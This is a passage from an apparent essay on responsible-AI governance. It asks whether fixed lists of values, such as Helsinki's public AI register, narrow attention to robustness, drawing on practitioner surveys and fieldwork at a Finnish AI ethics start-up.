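The wish for a reference book probably reflects a lack of time, since no team was short of ideas for fixing a problem. A developer may know that more varied data would help but not have a spare week to work out which data and how much.

Most of these interviews predate AESIA's guide and the ISO/IEC draft, both from December 2025, which offer some help with planning tests and monitoring. Documentation is up to the companies that make the models. One developer told Gao and colleagues, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Better tools would only partly solve that problem. A dashboard can show that a speech recogniser misunderstands 12% of what children in one valley say, but somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable in a reading lesson.

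### Whether a fixed list narrows the work

Moats's *The Narrowing of Values* describes how an abstract value narrows as people build something from it. He and Sonja Trifuljesko did long-term fieldwork at an AI ethics start-up in Finland that helped the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam create public registers of their AI systems. The start-up began with a range of principles and settled on transparency, which seemed to make the others achievable. It then needed to build something that embodied transparency, and chose a register in which developers disclose facts about their systems. By the end, transparency meant organisations reporting information about themselves.

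The start-up needed the cooperation of AI developers, city governments and the public, and these groups inevitably influenced what the value could mean, so its meaning could narrow without anyone intending it. Moats thinks some narrowing is unavoidable, since no team can take every action that a principle might suggest.

His case concerns transparency, but the register also shows how values that a team passes over can go unreported. The City of Helsinki (2020) recommended that governments disclose eight aspects of each system: its purpose and effects, which data it uses, how it processes them, how its results can be explained, who is accountable for it, how people supervise it, how it avoids discrimination, and what its operators do about the risks. Robustness is not a separate item, so an official could discuss it under risks but could also fill in all eight without mentioning how the system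 performs when conditions change.

The surveys give only weak evidence that developers reduce robustness to whatever a software library can test, such as a standard set of attacks, which was the danger that followed from Hagendorff's criticism of technical fixes. Adversarial samples were among the least popular methods in Baldassarre and colleagues' study, and only one respondent's team had looked for a tool to automate a repair. If these teams are narrowing robustness, they are narrowing it to the quality of the dataset.

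A fixed list also reflects the priorities of whoever wrote it. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose the five most important of 12 values. They compared a representative sample of 516 people in the US with 607 online crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners. The representative sample chose safety most often, at 76%, and more than 60% chose performance. Practitioners chose both less often, and chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

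Robustness was not one of the survey's 12 values, so respondents could not choose it. The closest value was safety, which the survey described as systems performing reliably and safely, with developers anticipating and reducing harm. If practitioners alone decide which values deserve time, safety may get less than the public would want. However, the practitioners surveyed were hardly typical, because the researchers recruited most of them through Twitter. The survey also has the problem it investigates, because the researchers took most of the 12 values from existing guidelines.

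What people choose from a list may not match what they do at work either. Practitioners in this survey favoured fairness, while ten of the 15 people Wang and colleagues interviewed rated it unimportant or nearly so. The two studies used different samples and asked different questions. Jakesch and colleagues asked about AI systems in general, and Wang and colleagues asked about the interviewee's own field. Someone who detects altered documents can care about fairness in AI and still see little use for it in their own work.

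The main argument for a fixed list is that it makes different teams' work comparable. Wang and colleagues describe a common set of quality attributes as a "shared vocabulary" for discussions between fields. In Bruijne and colleagues' project, the partners initially understood words such as "reliability" and "resilience" differently, and agreeing on the meanings made it easier to work together.

A required list of values also helps an auditor or a customer notice what a company has left out. If every company chose its own values, a supplier of recruitment software could omit robustness, and nobody could tell whether it had forgotten the subject or avoided it. The list matters most for values that clients don't ask about, and robustness seems to be one of them.

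The defence holds for omissions, but a shared heading is not enough to make suppliers' answers comparable, because one supplier may write about attacks under "robustness" and another about new accents. Bruijne and colleagues' partners benefited from agreeing on what the words meant. A list offers the same benefit only if the team puts a complete four-part claim under the heading.

Moats suggests judging a narrowed value by how easily outsiders can reopen it. He also asks why teams start from principles when they could start from a problem and then decide which principles apply. The speech recogniser for rural children fits the second approach, since its developer had particular children in mind and recorded people who spoke like them. An auditor would still want to find the result under "robustness", with the error rate for each accent tested. A teacher whose pupils the system can't understand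 could then see that nobody tested their accent and ask for it to be added.
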